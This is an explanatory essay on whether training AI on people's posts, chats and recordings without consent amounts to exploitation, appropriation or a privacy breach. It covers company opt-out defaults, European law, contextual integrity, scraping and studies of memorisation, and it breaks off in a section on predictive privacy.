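# Exploitation and appropriation: what is wrong with training AI on people's data without their consent

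## Whose data trains AI systems, and what were those people asked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers learn from things that people have written, drawn, photographed and said. The program at the core of such a system is called a model, and the text, images, sound and logs from which it learns patterns are its training data. A developer is the company or laboratory that trains the model, and a contributor is anyone whose data is used to train it, knowingly or not. Most contributors made their material for some other purpose, often before the model existed. Some had accepted a website's terms that turned out to cover AI training, and many had agreed to nothing.

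Critics often call it theft to train AI on people's data without their consent. The drawing app Procreate advertises itself with the claim that generative AI is "built on a foundation of theft", according to *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*. The accusation draws on two older and more exact charges, exploitation and appropriation. Exploitation is taking advantage of someone in a way that is unfair, degrading or dominating, and philosophers dispute which of these makes it wrong. Appropriation is taking something as one's own, whether it was unowned, held in common or someone else's. Both ideas have long histories in moral philosophy and in critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that descends from Marx. But the problem, if there is one, may simply be that nobody consented, that training invades privacy, or that the gains go to the wrong people.

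A company can often point to an agreement of some sort, so we need to define meaningful consent, which has four conditions. It is informed, so the person knows what the developer will do with the data. It is free, so the person could refuse without losing something they cannot reasonably be expected to give up. It is specific to the use, which rules out a general permission given years earlier for something else. Finally, the person can withdraw it later, and withdrawing it has some effect.

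Data labellers, who are paid to tag images or grade a model's answers, are not contributors in this sense. They took a job, and the questions about them concern their pay and working conditions.

### How training works and where the data comes from

A developer first collects material and cleans it, for example by removing duplicate pages. Software then cuts the text into tokens, short chunks that are often a common word or part of a longer one. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with what the writer wrote and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. This process repeats across an enormous quantity of text. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says it trains its models on trillions of tokens, counting pieces of images and milliseconds of video as well as words. Anthropic's *Model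 Training Notice* describes the resulting model as working much like a sophisticated autocomplete. In post-training, human reviewers rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings and carefully prepared examples to make the model more useful and less likely to give harmful replies.

A trained model mostly retains patterns from the contributors' work. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says that its models do not store text like a database and cannot consult the original data after training. This is usually accurate, though models sometimes reproduce whole passages from their training data. Deleting a document from a developer's files therefore does not remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.

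Developers get data by several routes, the best known of which is scraping, or copying web pages automatically and in bulk. Anthropic's scraper, ClaudeBot, collects pages that anyone can open in a browser. The company says it avoids password-protected pages and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists what automated visitors may copy. The operator controls that file, so an artist who posts on somebody else's platform has no say in what it contains.

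A company that owns a platform can collect data from its own users without scraping. Meta lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among its sources, along with people's exchanges with its AI features. Such chat logs are useful to any developer with a popular chatbot because they record what people ask for and where the answers fail.

Developers also license or buy archives. Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, according to *Muse highlights privacy, copyright issues in AI training* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic's list of sources includes printed texts and private datasets from businesses. By November 2026 the market had spread to office files and emails, according to a WIRED article quoted in *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American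 advocacy group. EPIC has filed a brief supporting flight attendants whose union objects to such a deal. Nearly all the sellers say that no personally identifying information goes into the models, but EPIC's general counsel doubts that removing names is enough.

Data is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. However a developer obtains an illustrator's portfolio, and even if it copies the portfolio ten thousand times, the illustrator still has every picture. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher behind much American thinking about copyright, had in mind physical necessities such as land and grain, which are rival, when he explained how a person comes to own something. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* concedes that his theory therefore fits creative work imperfectly. Anyone who says that developers have taken something needs to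 explain what the contributor no longer has. The contributor may have lost customers, who are rival because a commission that goes to an image generator does not also go to the illustrator.

### Default settings in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer consumer chatbots that train on conversations unless the user acts to prevent it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations "unless you opt out". The training material can include typed prompts, the model's replies and, according to OpenAI's help page, images and files. To refuse, a user opens Settings, then Data Controls, and turns off a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI also accepts requests through a privacy portal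 and exempts temporary chats. It promises not to train on new conversations from users who opt out. OpenAI leaves data from businesses that buy ChatGPT out of training unless they ask to share it.

Google's chatbot, Gemini, has a setting called "Keep activity", which is on by default for users aged 18 or over. It controls the user's chat history, as the name suggests, but it also allows Google to train models on the chats and show some of them to human reviewers. Users can switch it off on the activity page, but Gemini then loses its connection to Gmail, Google Docs and other services, which affects how free the choice is. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps chats that have already been reviewed for up to three years even if the user deletes them, and no Gemini setting stops it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

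According to Google's notice, the company's legal ground for training on typed chats under European Union and British law is "legitimate interests", which requires safeguards but not the user's consent. Google does ask for consent before it uses audio from Gemini's voice mode to improve its services, and that setting is off by default.

Anthropic used to be the exception. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect in February, ruled out training on users' chats unless its safety systems had flagged them or the user had reported them or opted in. On 28 August the company announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), under which people on the Free, Pro and Max plans would choose whether to allow training. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps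 new and resumed chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. The changes did not affect customers on commercial terms, such as companies and government bodies.

Whether this counts as asking depends on how the screen is set up. Anthropic presents the change as a choice for users, and its pop-up does require an answer. But Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* found the training option already switched on for new users at sign-up. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for the monitoring project Open Terms Archive, describes the revision as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's own documents are inconsistent. Its training notice refers to chats "where the user has opted into" training, while its privacy policy, as recorded by ConductAtlas, allows training "unless you opt out through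 your account settings". The second wording is more accurate when the switch is already on, because someone who clicks through the screen without reading it has agreed only by not opting out.

A Claude user can change the setting at any time under Privacy, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeated that commitment in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, once a user turns the setting off, the company stops using their stored chats in future training runs. The data stays in runs that have already begun and in models already trained on it, and the company may still use flagged conversations in safety research and in its internal safety models.

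Meta has offered less. In November 2024, Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* found that the company trained on people's conversations with its chatbot and let only users in Europe and Brazil opt out. Users elsewhere could delete their conversations, and Meta said it would not use deleted material for future training.

Meta has trained AI on posts made long before its chatbot existed. At an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024, a senator put it to Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, that the company had taken every photo and text posted on Facebook and Instagram since 2007 unless the user had deliberately made it private. "Correct," Claybaugh replied, as quoted in Fortune's *Meta admits in Australia hearing that it trains AI on user data* (2024). People posting in 2007 could not have had a generative model in mind, so anything they agreed to by leaving a post public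 was not specific to this use. *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* (Evans, 2024) reports that Meta gave users in the European Union a way to refuse but did not give Australians one.

In July 2026 Meta applied the same kind of default to something more visible when it launched Muse Image, an image generator with a feature that let anyone type the name of a public Instagram account and make pictures from its photos. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) reported that the permission was on by default. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that account holders received no notice when somebody used their likeness, and quoted the advocacy group Public Citizen's objection that a person's face had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". SAG-AFTRA, the American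 actors' union, said that only a clear opt-in would be acceptable, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Meta withdrew the feature three days after the launch and conceded in *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark".

The feature used the photos as references when someone asked for a picture, which did not require training the model on them, so the dispute was not strictly about training. Withdrawing the feature did not change Meta's training on public posts. Visibility may have played a part, since people could see at once what the feature did with a face but cannot see training happen. The default is common. Surfshark, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in the finding, reports that eight of the ten most popular social media platforms set permission for AI training to "on"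 by default, and Davison adds that Reddit offers no opt-out.

### Five cases

Five invented contributors, each close to something that really happens, make it possible to test the rival explanations on the same facts.

The forum writer has spent years answering strangers' questions about plumbing for free because she likes to help. The platform licenses its archive to a developer and keeps the fee. Years ago she accepted the platform's standard terms of service, which gave it broad rights over her posts and which she could accept or refuse but not negotiate. She has never dealt with the developer, and her answers are still on the forum for anyone to read.

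The chatbot user talks to an assistant most evenings about work, money and a failing marriage. The setting that permits training was on when he opened his account, and he has never changed it. Unlike the forum writer, he deals with the developer directly, and he gets a service he values in return, so he comes closest of the five to having consented.

The illustrator posted her portfolio online to attract clients. A developer scraped it without asking her, and clients who once hired her now generate pictures in a similar style for a fraction of her price. Her real counterparts include Sarah Andersen, a comics artist who also posts work free to view and is the first named plaintiff in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit against the makers of image generators. The court dismissed most of the claims early on but let one for direct copyright infringement proceed, which alleged that Stability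 AI had copied billions of images to train its model. Of the individuals in the five cases, only the illustrator has clearly lost income.

The bystander has no account with any AI developer. A friend pasted a long message from her, which gave her name and described her illness, into a chatbot and asked how to reply. If the friend's setting permits training, the developer may use the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that this includes material a user copies into it. Anthropic lets people who are not its customers request deletion, with exceptions, but the bystander would first have to learn that the conversation took place. Children can be in the same position. The Nightly's *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos* reports that Claybaugh told the Australian inquiry that Meta did not use photos from children's accounts, then accepted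 under questioning that it did use photos of children that adults had posted publicly.

A language has a few thousand speakers, most of them old. Some of them recorded stories and conversations so that their grandchildren could learn the language, and a developer later used the recordings to train a speech model that it sells. They had agreed to be recorded, but not to the training of a model. The model might help keep the language alive, but it might also leave an outside company in control of the main tool for using the language on a phone. No single speaker owns the language, so it is hard to say whose permission the developer should have sought, or whether a majority could have given it for the rest.

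## Is the wrong simply that nobody agreed?

The simplest explanation for the wrong in the five cases is that developers used people's material without their agreement. Consent matters because it makes permissible what would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon who operates without a patient's permission assaults him, even if the same cut would have been treatment had he agreed. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe consent as a gateway that gives others access to something normally protected, such as personal data or a recording of someone's voice.

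Philosophers often describe consent as waiving a claim. The patient has a claim against the surgeon that she not cut him, and his consent waives that claim and releases her from the matching duty. She then does not wrong him by operating, even if the operation is unwise. Where a person has no claim, there is nothing to waive, so nobody needs to ask for consent.

The conditions for valid consent come largely from medicine. Doctors once told patients little and decided for them. As Pistilli and Trevelin recount, that changed after the medical atrocities of the Second World War, and from the 1970s bioethicists asked that patients have the capacity to decide, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, sets much the same conditions and adds that the agreement must be unambiguous.

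### Why clicking "accept" falls short

*Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), by the American legal scholar Daniel Solove, argues that privacy law cannot rest on choices of this kind. Solove used "privacy self-management" to describe the prevailing American approach, in which companies publish notices and individuals decide what to accept. He objected that few people read the notices and fewer understand them. Even a perfectly diligent reader would deal with too many companies to manage each one, and she could not judge the risk of a disclosure today if the harm depends on what somebody combines it with years later. Solove was writing before generative AI, but most of the case against relying on consent for AI training extends his argument.

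Chatbots have made privacy policies harder to read. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 privacy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. The Stanford team coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second member checked each person's coding. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, after accounting for Anthropic's change of terms later that year. For Amazon, the team relied on a notice in the chatbot itself because the company's written policies did not mention AI training.

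OpenAI alone described its practices across at least six documents, and nearly every company described some practices only in secondary pages. Only Microsoft said that it removed details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. The team read only what developers tell people, so it could not establish what developers do with the chats. But what developers tell people is the right evidence on whether users could have given informed consent, and someone who read only the main policy would often have missed important information.

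People's freedom to refuse varies more than critics tend to allow. ChatGPT and Claude users can turn training off and keep the service, so the complaint there is more about defaults and inattention than pressure. Users have less freedom on a platform that already holds years of their work. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* points out that many users joined long before generative AI existed, so the platform is not offering them a service in return for a licence. They can either grant the licence or leave a service they already use. If the forum writer left, she would lose the people she writes for, and leaving would not by itself remove her answers from the archive.

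King and colleagues also found that developers typically exempt business customers' data from training by default, as OpenAI does. So developers can run a chatbot on opt-in terms, and they do so for customers with more bargaining power.

Even a clear notice might not tell people what they were agreeing to, which Pistilli and Trevelin call the scope problem. They imagine a voice actor who records samples to train a model to narrate audiobooks. The same model could later produce hate speech or a political endorsement in her voice, and no list of uses could cover everything it might generate. They conclude that people can consent to training but cannot meaningfully consent to the many outputs that follow.

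That seems too strong. Nobody foresees every consequence of a permission, and people who donate tissue to a biobank often agree to research that no one has planned yet. Such broad consent is tolerable because an ethics committee limits the research and someone is accountable for it. The actor could likewise permit only narration, if the developer could enforce that limit. The forum writer is worse off than the actor because she had no idea there would be a model when she accepted the platform's terms.

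One person's consent can also expose someone else. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), called this the "tyranny of the minority". If enough customers tell a shop they are pregnant, the shop can learn what pregnant women buy and pick out others who have told it nothing. Pistilli and Trevelin retell a story about the American retailer Target, which sent a teenager advertisements for baby products before her father knew she was pregnant. Refusing does not help much in such a case, because the company only needs enough other people to consent.

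Much the same is true of training. If a third of the speakers of a small language agree to a speech model, the developer may have all the recordings it needs, whatever the rest think. The bystander is exposed more directly, because her friend handed over the bystander's own words, and the setting on the friend's account records only the friend's choice.

Withdrawal comes too late once a model has learned from the data. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that only retraining could remove the data's influence, and that its cost and complexity make complete removal nearly impossible. Consent to something irreversible can still be valid, as when a patient agrees to have his appendix removed. But because the operation can't be undone, surgeons ask first and take particular care to explain it. With an opt-out, training may begin before the person knows there is a choice.

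### What people say about being asked

These defects would matter less if most contributors would have agreed anyway. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether companies should be free to train on copyrighted material without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Among academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 64% were against and 31% in favour.

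Loakman and Lin received 336 responses in 2025 and kept 212 from the public and 76 from practitioners. They dropped practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below the middle of a five-point scale. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and most respondents lived in Europe, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for any country's population. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the practitioners objected, and they can hardly have misunderstood the technology. Loakman and Lin suggest that the practitioners who disagreed may find licensing slow and expensive, and note that their careers can benefit from faster development. The question was about copyright, so the answers apply well to the illustrator's case but are little evidence of what people think about the use of chat logs.

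Some authors and publishers print a refusal of AI training in their books. For *Don't train your model on my novel*, Brown, Lamb and Byl sampled 246 bestsellers and new releases in 15 genres on Amazon's Canadian site around the end of 2024. Nearly all the books had been published since January 2024, and the researchers could read the copyright pages of all but a few. They found statements forbidding AI training in 29 of 187 bestsellers (15%) and 13 of 77 new releases (17%), with some books on both lists. The rate was almost the same for traditionally published books (17%) as for self-published ones (16%).

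These figures do not measure authors' opinions directly. Self-published authors usually write their own statement, but a traditional publisher tends to use one wording for all its books. The Bookseller's *Penguin Random House underscores copyright protection in AI rebuff* reports that the world's largest trade publisher decided to put a refusal in every new and reprinted book, whatever the author thinks. The lack of a refusal in a book also does not show that its author agreed, since many authors may never have considered the question.

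Brown and colleagues doubt that the statements have any more legal force than an ordinary copyright notice. But the statements do have some moral force, because a developer who defends scraping by saying that most writers would not mind cannot say that about a writer who has refused in print.

### How European law permits training without consent

European privacy law is among the strictest in the world, yet it does not make consent a general condition of training. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of several. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", on which Google relies for typed chats. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explained how this basis applies to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board says that no legal basis ranks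 above the others, so a developer does not have to seek consent before considering another.

A developer that relies on legitimate interests has to pass a three-step test:

1. It identifies an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to assist users can count.
2. It shows that the processing is necessary. If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose, or if there is a less intrusive way to achieve it, the developer fails.
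3. It weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses.

In the third step, regulators can consider what people could reasonably expect, based on factors such as whether the data was public, what privacy settings the original website offered, and whether the person has any relationship with the developer or even knows that the data is online. People also have a limited right to object. They have to give grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer can continue if it demonstrates compelling reasons that override theirs.

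The Board recognises an interest in keeping control of one's own data, but a developer's case can outweigh it if strong enough. Someone who thinks the wrong is the missing consent would object that a person's refusal ought to settle the question rather than count as one consideration among several. The defence of the European approach is that many worthwhile uses of personal information, such as detecting fraud, could not continue if everyone had a veto.

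The forum writer would have a mixed case under this test. Her posts are public, which counts against her, but she has no relationship with the developer and could not have expected this use when she wrote them. The bystander has a stronger case, since she does not know that the developer has her message, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in Germany refused a consumer association's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative that would intrude less. It also gave weight to the posts being public and to users' ability to object. The judges were deciding an urgent application after a summary examination, so the ruling did not settle the law for the rest of Europe.

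Winning such a case might not give a contributor much control over the model. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous if the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it is insignificant. In its view, if running such a model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the developer's earlier breach in training it should not make running it unlawful.

EU copyright law also puts the burden on the person who objects. A 2019 directive allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right, for instance in machine-readable form for material online. Brown and colleagues found one novel, Joy Ellis's *Echoes on the Fens*, whose copyright page invokes the directive, but it was published in the United Kingdom, where the directive does not apply. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* warns that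 a plain sentence on a social media profile page might not count as machine-readable.

The EU may soon write legitimate interests for AI into the GDPR itself. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. At first the member states resisted. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that a draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, rejected the new article. Agence Europe noted that the privacy regulators would have accepted the article with safeguards.

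The governments changed course in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. Its Article 88bis would let companies develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the German government chiefly criticised weak protection for trade secrets, so consent does not seem to have been the main concern, at least for Germany.

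Commentators disagree about what the article would do. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". Expropriation is taking by confiscation, without even the form of an exchange. His group believes the article would let companies assume that their interest in AI outweighs people's privacy. Cornelißen argues that the balancing test would remain, because the article refers to the existing legitimate-interests provision, which includes that test, and that people would keep the right to object. On the wording Cornelißen describes, that reading looks more accurate. But noyb may still be right about the practical effect, because developers would find it easier to defend an interest that the legislature had already named.

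The Council's text is stricter about sensitive data such as health records, which it would allow in training data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. None of this is law yet. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once the Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political camps still disagreed widely in early October.

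### When nobody needs to ask, and when asking is not enough

The law could be mistaken about what is right, so we also need to ask whether using people's words without their consent is morally wrong in itself. People constantly use one another's published words without permission. A plumber can read the forum writer's answers and charge customers for what he learned. A critic can quote a novel in order to attack it. Search engines copy pages in bulk to build an index, and in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) an American court accepted the scanning of whole books for a searchable database. Most of us do not think the plumber or the critic wrongs the writer by failing to ask, because an author who publishes something has no claim against people reading or discussing it.

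A developer can argue that training a model on someone's writing is no different from reading it. A critic then has to say what separates a model from a reader, and there are several plausible answers. A model can absorb billions of pages, which no reader can. A chatbot may answer a question itself and keep the visitors a search engine would have sent to the writer's page. A model might also repeat a private detail to a stranger. But these answers are about scale, lost visitors and privacy rather than consent itself. They explain why a contributor might have a claim against training, and the absence of consent matters only once she has such a claim.

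The consent theorist could answer that people have a claim to control over their data for its own sake. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* describes a theory of copyright on which a creative work carries something of its author's personality, so training on it without consent crosses the author's personal boundaries. This is persuasive for the bystander's account of her illness or the chatbot user's messages about his marriage, but less so for advice on fixing a tap. And if people had a general right to control every use of what they publish, critics would need permission to quote novels.

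The chatbot user raises the opposite problem, because he did accept. His acceptance may not count, because he never looked at the setting. If he had read every document, understood the risks and left training on because he liked the service, the developer would have his permission, but the terms could still be unfair. Many philosophers hold that a person can consent to a deal that exploits him. His messages also describe his wife's conduct and their arguments in detail, and he cannot waive her claims for her.

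### How far opt-in consent would help

The natural reply is that these are arguments for better consent. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* proposes that American states require separate, specific and affirmative permission before anyone trains on users' posts. Silence would no longer count as agreement, and the data of people who do not understand the settings would be excluded by default. People would also make the choice before training, which matters because data is hard to remove from a trained model. King and colleagues found that Google already requires an opt-in before it trains on chats from users aged 13 to 18, so opt-in consent is workable, at least where a company deals with its users directly.

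For the chatbot user, opt-in would probably answer the complaint about consent, provided he kept the same service if he refused. It would also help the forum writer, as long as the platform had to ask her again about her old posts instead of relying on the terms she accepted years ago.

However, people tire of being asked to opt in. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission justified its changes to the cookie rules partly as a way to limit "consent fatigue". If every website and app asked about AI training, many people would click whatever made the box disappear. Solove's objection about scale would apply again, and a company could have a record of explicit consent from someone who had barely noticed the question.

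Requiring consent would do little for the bystander, because the developer would be asking her friend. It could ask the friend to confirm that everyone mentioned in a conversation had agreed, but few people would check, and the developer could not tell whether they had. If each speaker in the language community decided about her own recordings, a willing minority could still supply the data for a model of a language that belongs to all of them. Requiring everyone's agreement would let one person block a tool that the others wanted.

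If the illustrator could keep her portfolio out of the training data, as many artists are asking to do, she might still lose the same commissions. If enough other illustrators opted in, perhaps for a fee, the developer could build an image generator good enough to replace her using only the work of people who had agreed.

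## Is it a breach of privacy, even when the data was public?

Consent matters only where a person already has a claim over how others use her words, and privacy is the most familiar source of such a claim. Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) says that scraping for generative AI is enabling "a mass invasion of privacy". Developers usually answer that they scrape only pages anyone can read, but whether that is a good answer depends on what privacy is.

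One long-standing account treats privacy as control over information about oneself. In his classic statement of it, *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American legal scholar Alan Westin held that people should decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. This fits the chatbot user, who would like to choose who hears about his marriage. It fits the forum writer less well, because she chose to post where anyone could read her, and a developer can say she gave up control by doing so. The account also makes privacy depend largely on permission, so the problems with consent apply to it too. And it gives an odd result when a doctor reports an infectious disease to health officials against the patient's wishes. The patient has lost control of the information, but many people would say the doctor acted properly.

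### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, developed a rival theory called contextual integrity, partly to explain how people can have privacy interests in public. It holds that whether a flow of information breaches privacy depends on whether it violates the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. A doctor can pass a patient's symptoms to a specialist without breaching the patient's privacy, but not to the patient's employer.

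In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes every flow of information by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent, sale or a legal duty). An analyst has to specify all five, because a change in any one can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

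Suppose the forum writer answers a question about a leaking boiler and mentions that she once flooded her own kitchen.

| | Another member reads the post | A developer trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The writer | The writer |
| Sender | The writer, through the forum | The platform |
| Recipient | Someone with a leaking boiler | The developer |
| Type of information | Repair advice and a domestic anecdote | The same post, along with everything else she has posted |
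| Terms of transmission | A gift, open to replies, which she can edit or delete | A bulk sale, without notice to her, which she cannot undo |

Only the subject stays the same when published data is used for training, so the developer cannot defend that use just by showing that the original publication was acceptable. Nissenbaum similarly argues that one company recording ten of your shopping trips affects your privacy differently from ten people each glimpsing the contents of your trolley on a different day.

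A new flow of information that doesn't match existing norms is only presumed to be wrong, since otherwise the theory would condemn every innovation. The analyst then asks whose interests the flow serves, how it affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it advances the purposes of the setting. A plumbing forum exists so that people with leaks can get help from people who understand them. A chatbot trained on the archive could bring that help to many more people, but it could also draw away the visitors whose questions keep the forum going. The theory could therefore count the training as a breach of the forum writer's privacy or as acceptable, depending on what happens to the forum.

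The chatbot user's case fits the five parameters less neatly. The company receives his messages whether or not it trains on them, because it has to process them to reply. Training changes how the company uses the messages, but not who receives them. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". At PrivaCI (2025), a symposium for researchers who work with the theory, Bilgesu Sumer argued that people who make posts public do not expect anyone to train AI on them. She asked whether the theory needs extra parameters for this case too, but left the question open.

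Critics say the theory is too vague to apply. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls it a "distant ideal" for language models, partly because social norms are hard to define. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), thinks the vagueness would favour companies in court. A judge would have to choose an older setting to compare with the new one and then weigh its purposes. Diamantis expects the side with more money and more experience of such cases to win that argument more often. This is a prediction about judges, and he does not claim any other theory of privacy would do better.

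*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that once everyone comes to expect a practice such as AI training, it no longer counts as a violation under the theory. Companies can also speed this up. At PrivaCI (2026), Noah Apthorpe warned of "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes users' expectations so that a questionable data flow looks acceptable. Nissenbaum has a partial answer, because the second stage of her test lets an analyst judge the settled norm as well as the new practice. But she starts with a presumption in favour of settled norms, and she admits that critics may find this naive where powerful interests established them.

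### Scraping pages that anyone can read

The American privacy scholars Solove and Hartzog (2025) argue in *The Great Scrape* that bulk scraping of personal data conflicts with almost every basic principle of privacy law, even when the pages are public. These principles date from the 1970s, when large computer databases began to cause alarm. Under them, an organisation should say why it is collecting data, collect only what that purpose requires, tell the people concerned and keep the data secure. It should also let people see, correct and delete the data it holds about them, and pass the data only to recipients who accept similar duties.

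A scraper typically does none of this. It collects whatever it can reach, without people's knowledge and often before anyone has decided what the data is for. Scraping also undermines the promises of companies that do follow the rules. If the forum writer deletes a post, the platform can remove its copy, but scrapers unknown to both of them may still have theirs.

Solove and Hartzog think the defence that the data was "publicly available" confuses several meanings of "public". The word can mean that many people know something, or that an authority has released it for general use. It can also mean "not private", in which case the defence assumes what it is supposed to prove. Most posts are public only in the weak sense that strangers could find them. Few strangers do, and people rely on this when they post. Xiao, in *Bad Bots*, also argues that people post in conditions of obscurity and trust,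 which gives them a privacy interest in what they post.

American law has sometimes protected obscurity of this kind. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the FBI could withhold its summaries of people's criminal histories from reporters, even though much of the information was already in public records. The court saw "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary in one place.

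The strongest objection comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, which describes scraping as "simply machine-automated web browsing". A human visitor could copy the same words from the same pages by hand. If that would wrong nobody, it is not obvious why doing it with software would. Solove and Hartzog reply that the difference in scale is so large that scraping becomes a different kind of act. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system by scraping more than three billion images, which it could never have collected by hand.

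This reply works well against Clearview, whose product exists to identify people. It is weaker against the developer of a language model, who wants the model to learn how people explain boilers and has no interest in this particular writer. Solove and Hartzog classify scraping as surveillance, which they define, following the sociologist David Lyon, as focused attention to personal details in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. Collecting text to learn patterns of language does not clearly involve paying that kind of attention to anyone.

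Search engines and web archives also break many of the same privacy principles. Solove and Hartzog accept that a complete ban on scraping would damage search, journalism and research, and would help large platforms that already own plenty of data. They would permit scraping that serves the public interest. But if some scraping is permissible even though it breaks privacy principles, then breaking them isn't enough to make scraping for AI wrong. Their argument does establish that developers need to justify scraping a page with more than the fact that it was public.

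### How much models memorise

The privacy risk also depends on how much of a person's text the model memorises. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that a model has memorised a passage when training has made it far more likely to output that passage than any alternative. Researchers usually can't locate the passage inside the model, so they test for memorisation by trying to make the model repeat its training data.

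Models seem to repeat very little of their training data in ordinary use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three models whose developers had published all the training data, so the team could search that data for every output. They counted outputs of at least 50 tokens that appeared in full in a training document. These made up at most 0.03% of outputs when the prompts were ordinary sentences, and between 0.14% and 0.52% when the prompts were the openings of real training documents. With no prompt, the models often repeated about as much as they did when given a document's opening, but most of this was text that occurs many times online, such as software licences.

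A determined user can sometimes get much more. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on commercial chatbots in 2025 that recovered nearly all of a few famous books from one model, though most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

Models can also reproduce personal details from their training data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, gave versions of Pythia, an older open model, the words that came just before 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in its training data. The largest version they tested reproduced 13.6% of these details exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%.

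Some apparent leaks may not be memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model can reproduce text it never trained on, for instance when a user has just pasted it into the conversation. A sound test therefore compares passages from the training data with similar passages from outside it.

The bystander's message probably appears only once in the training data, so a model is much less likely to repeat it than a software licence or a bestseller. There is still some chance that it will, and she cannot find out how large that chance is. Barmina and colleagues could check their models only because the training data was public, and most developers do not publish their training data.

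### Predictive privacy

A model can expose someone without repeating any of its training data. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff described this problem in *Predictive privacy* (2021). Like the shop that learned to spot pregnant customers, a company takes a pattern learned from people who volunteered their data, applies it to someone who did not, and treats the resulting guess as a known fact about her.

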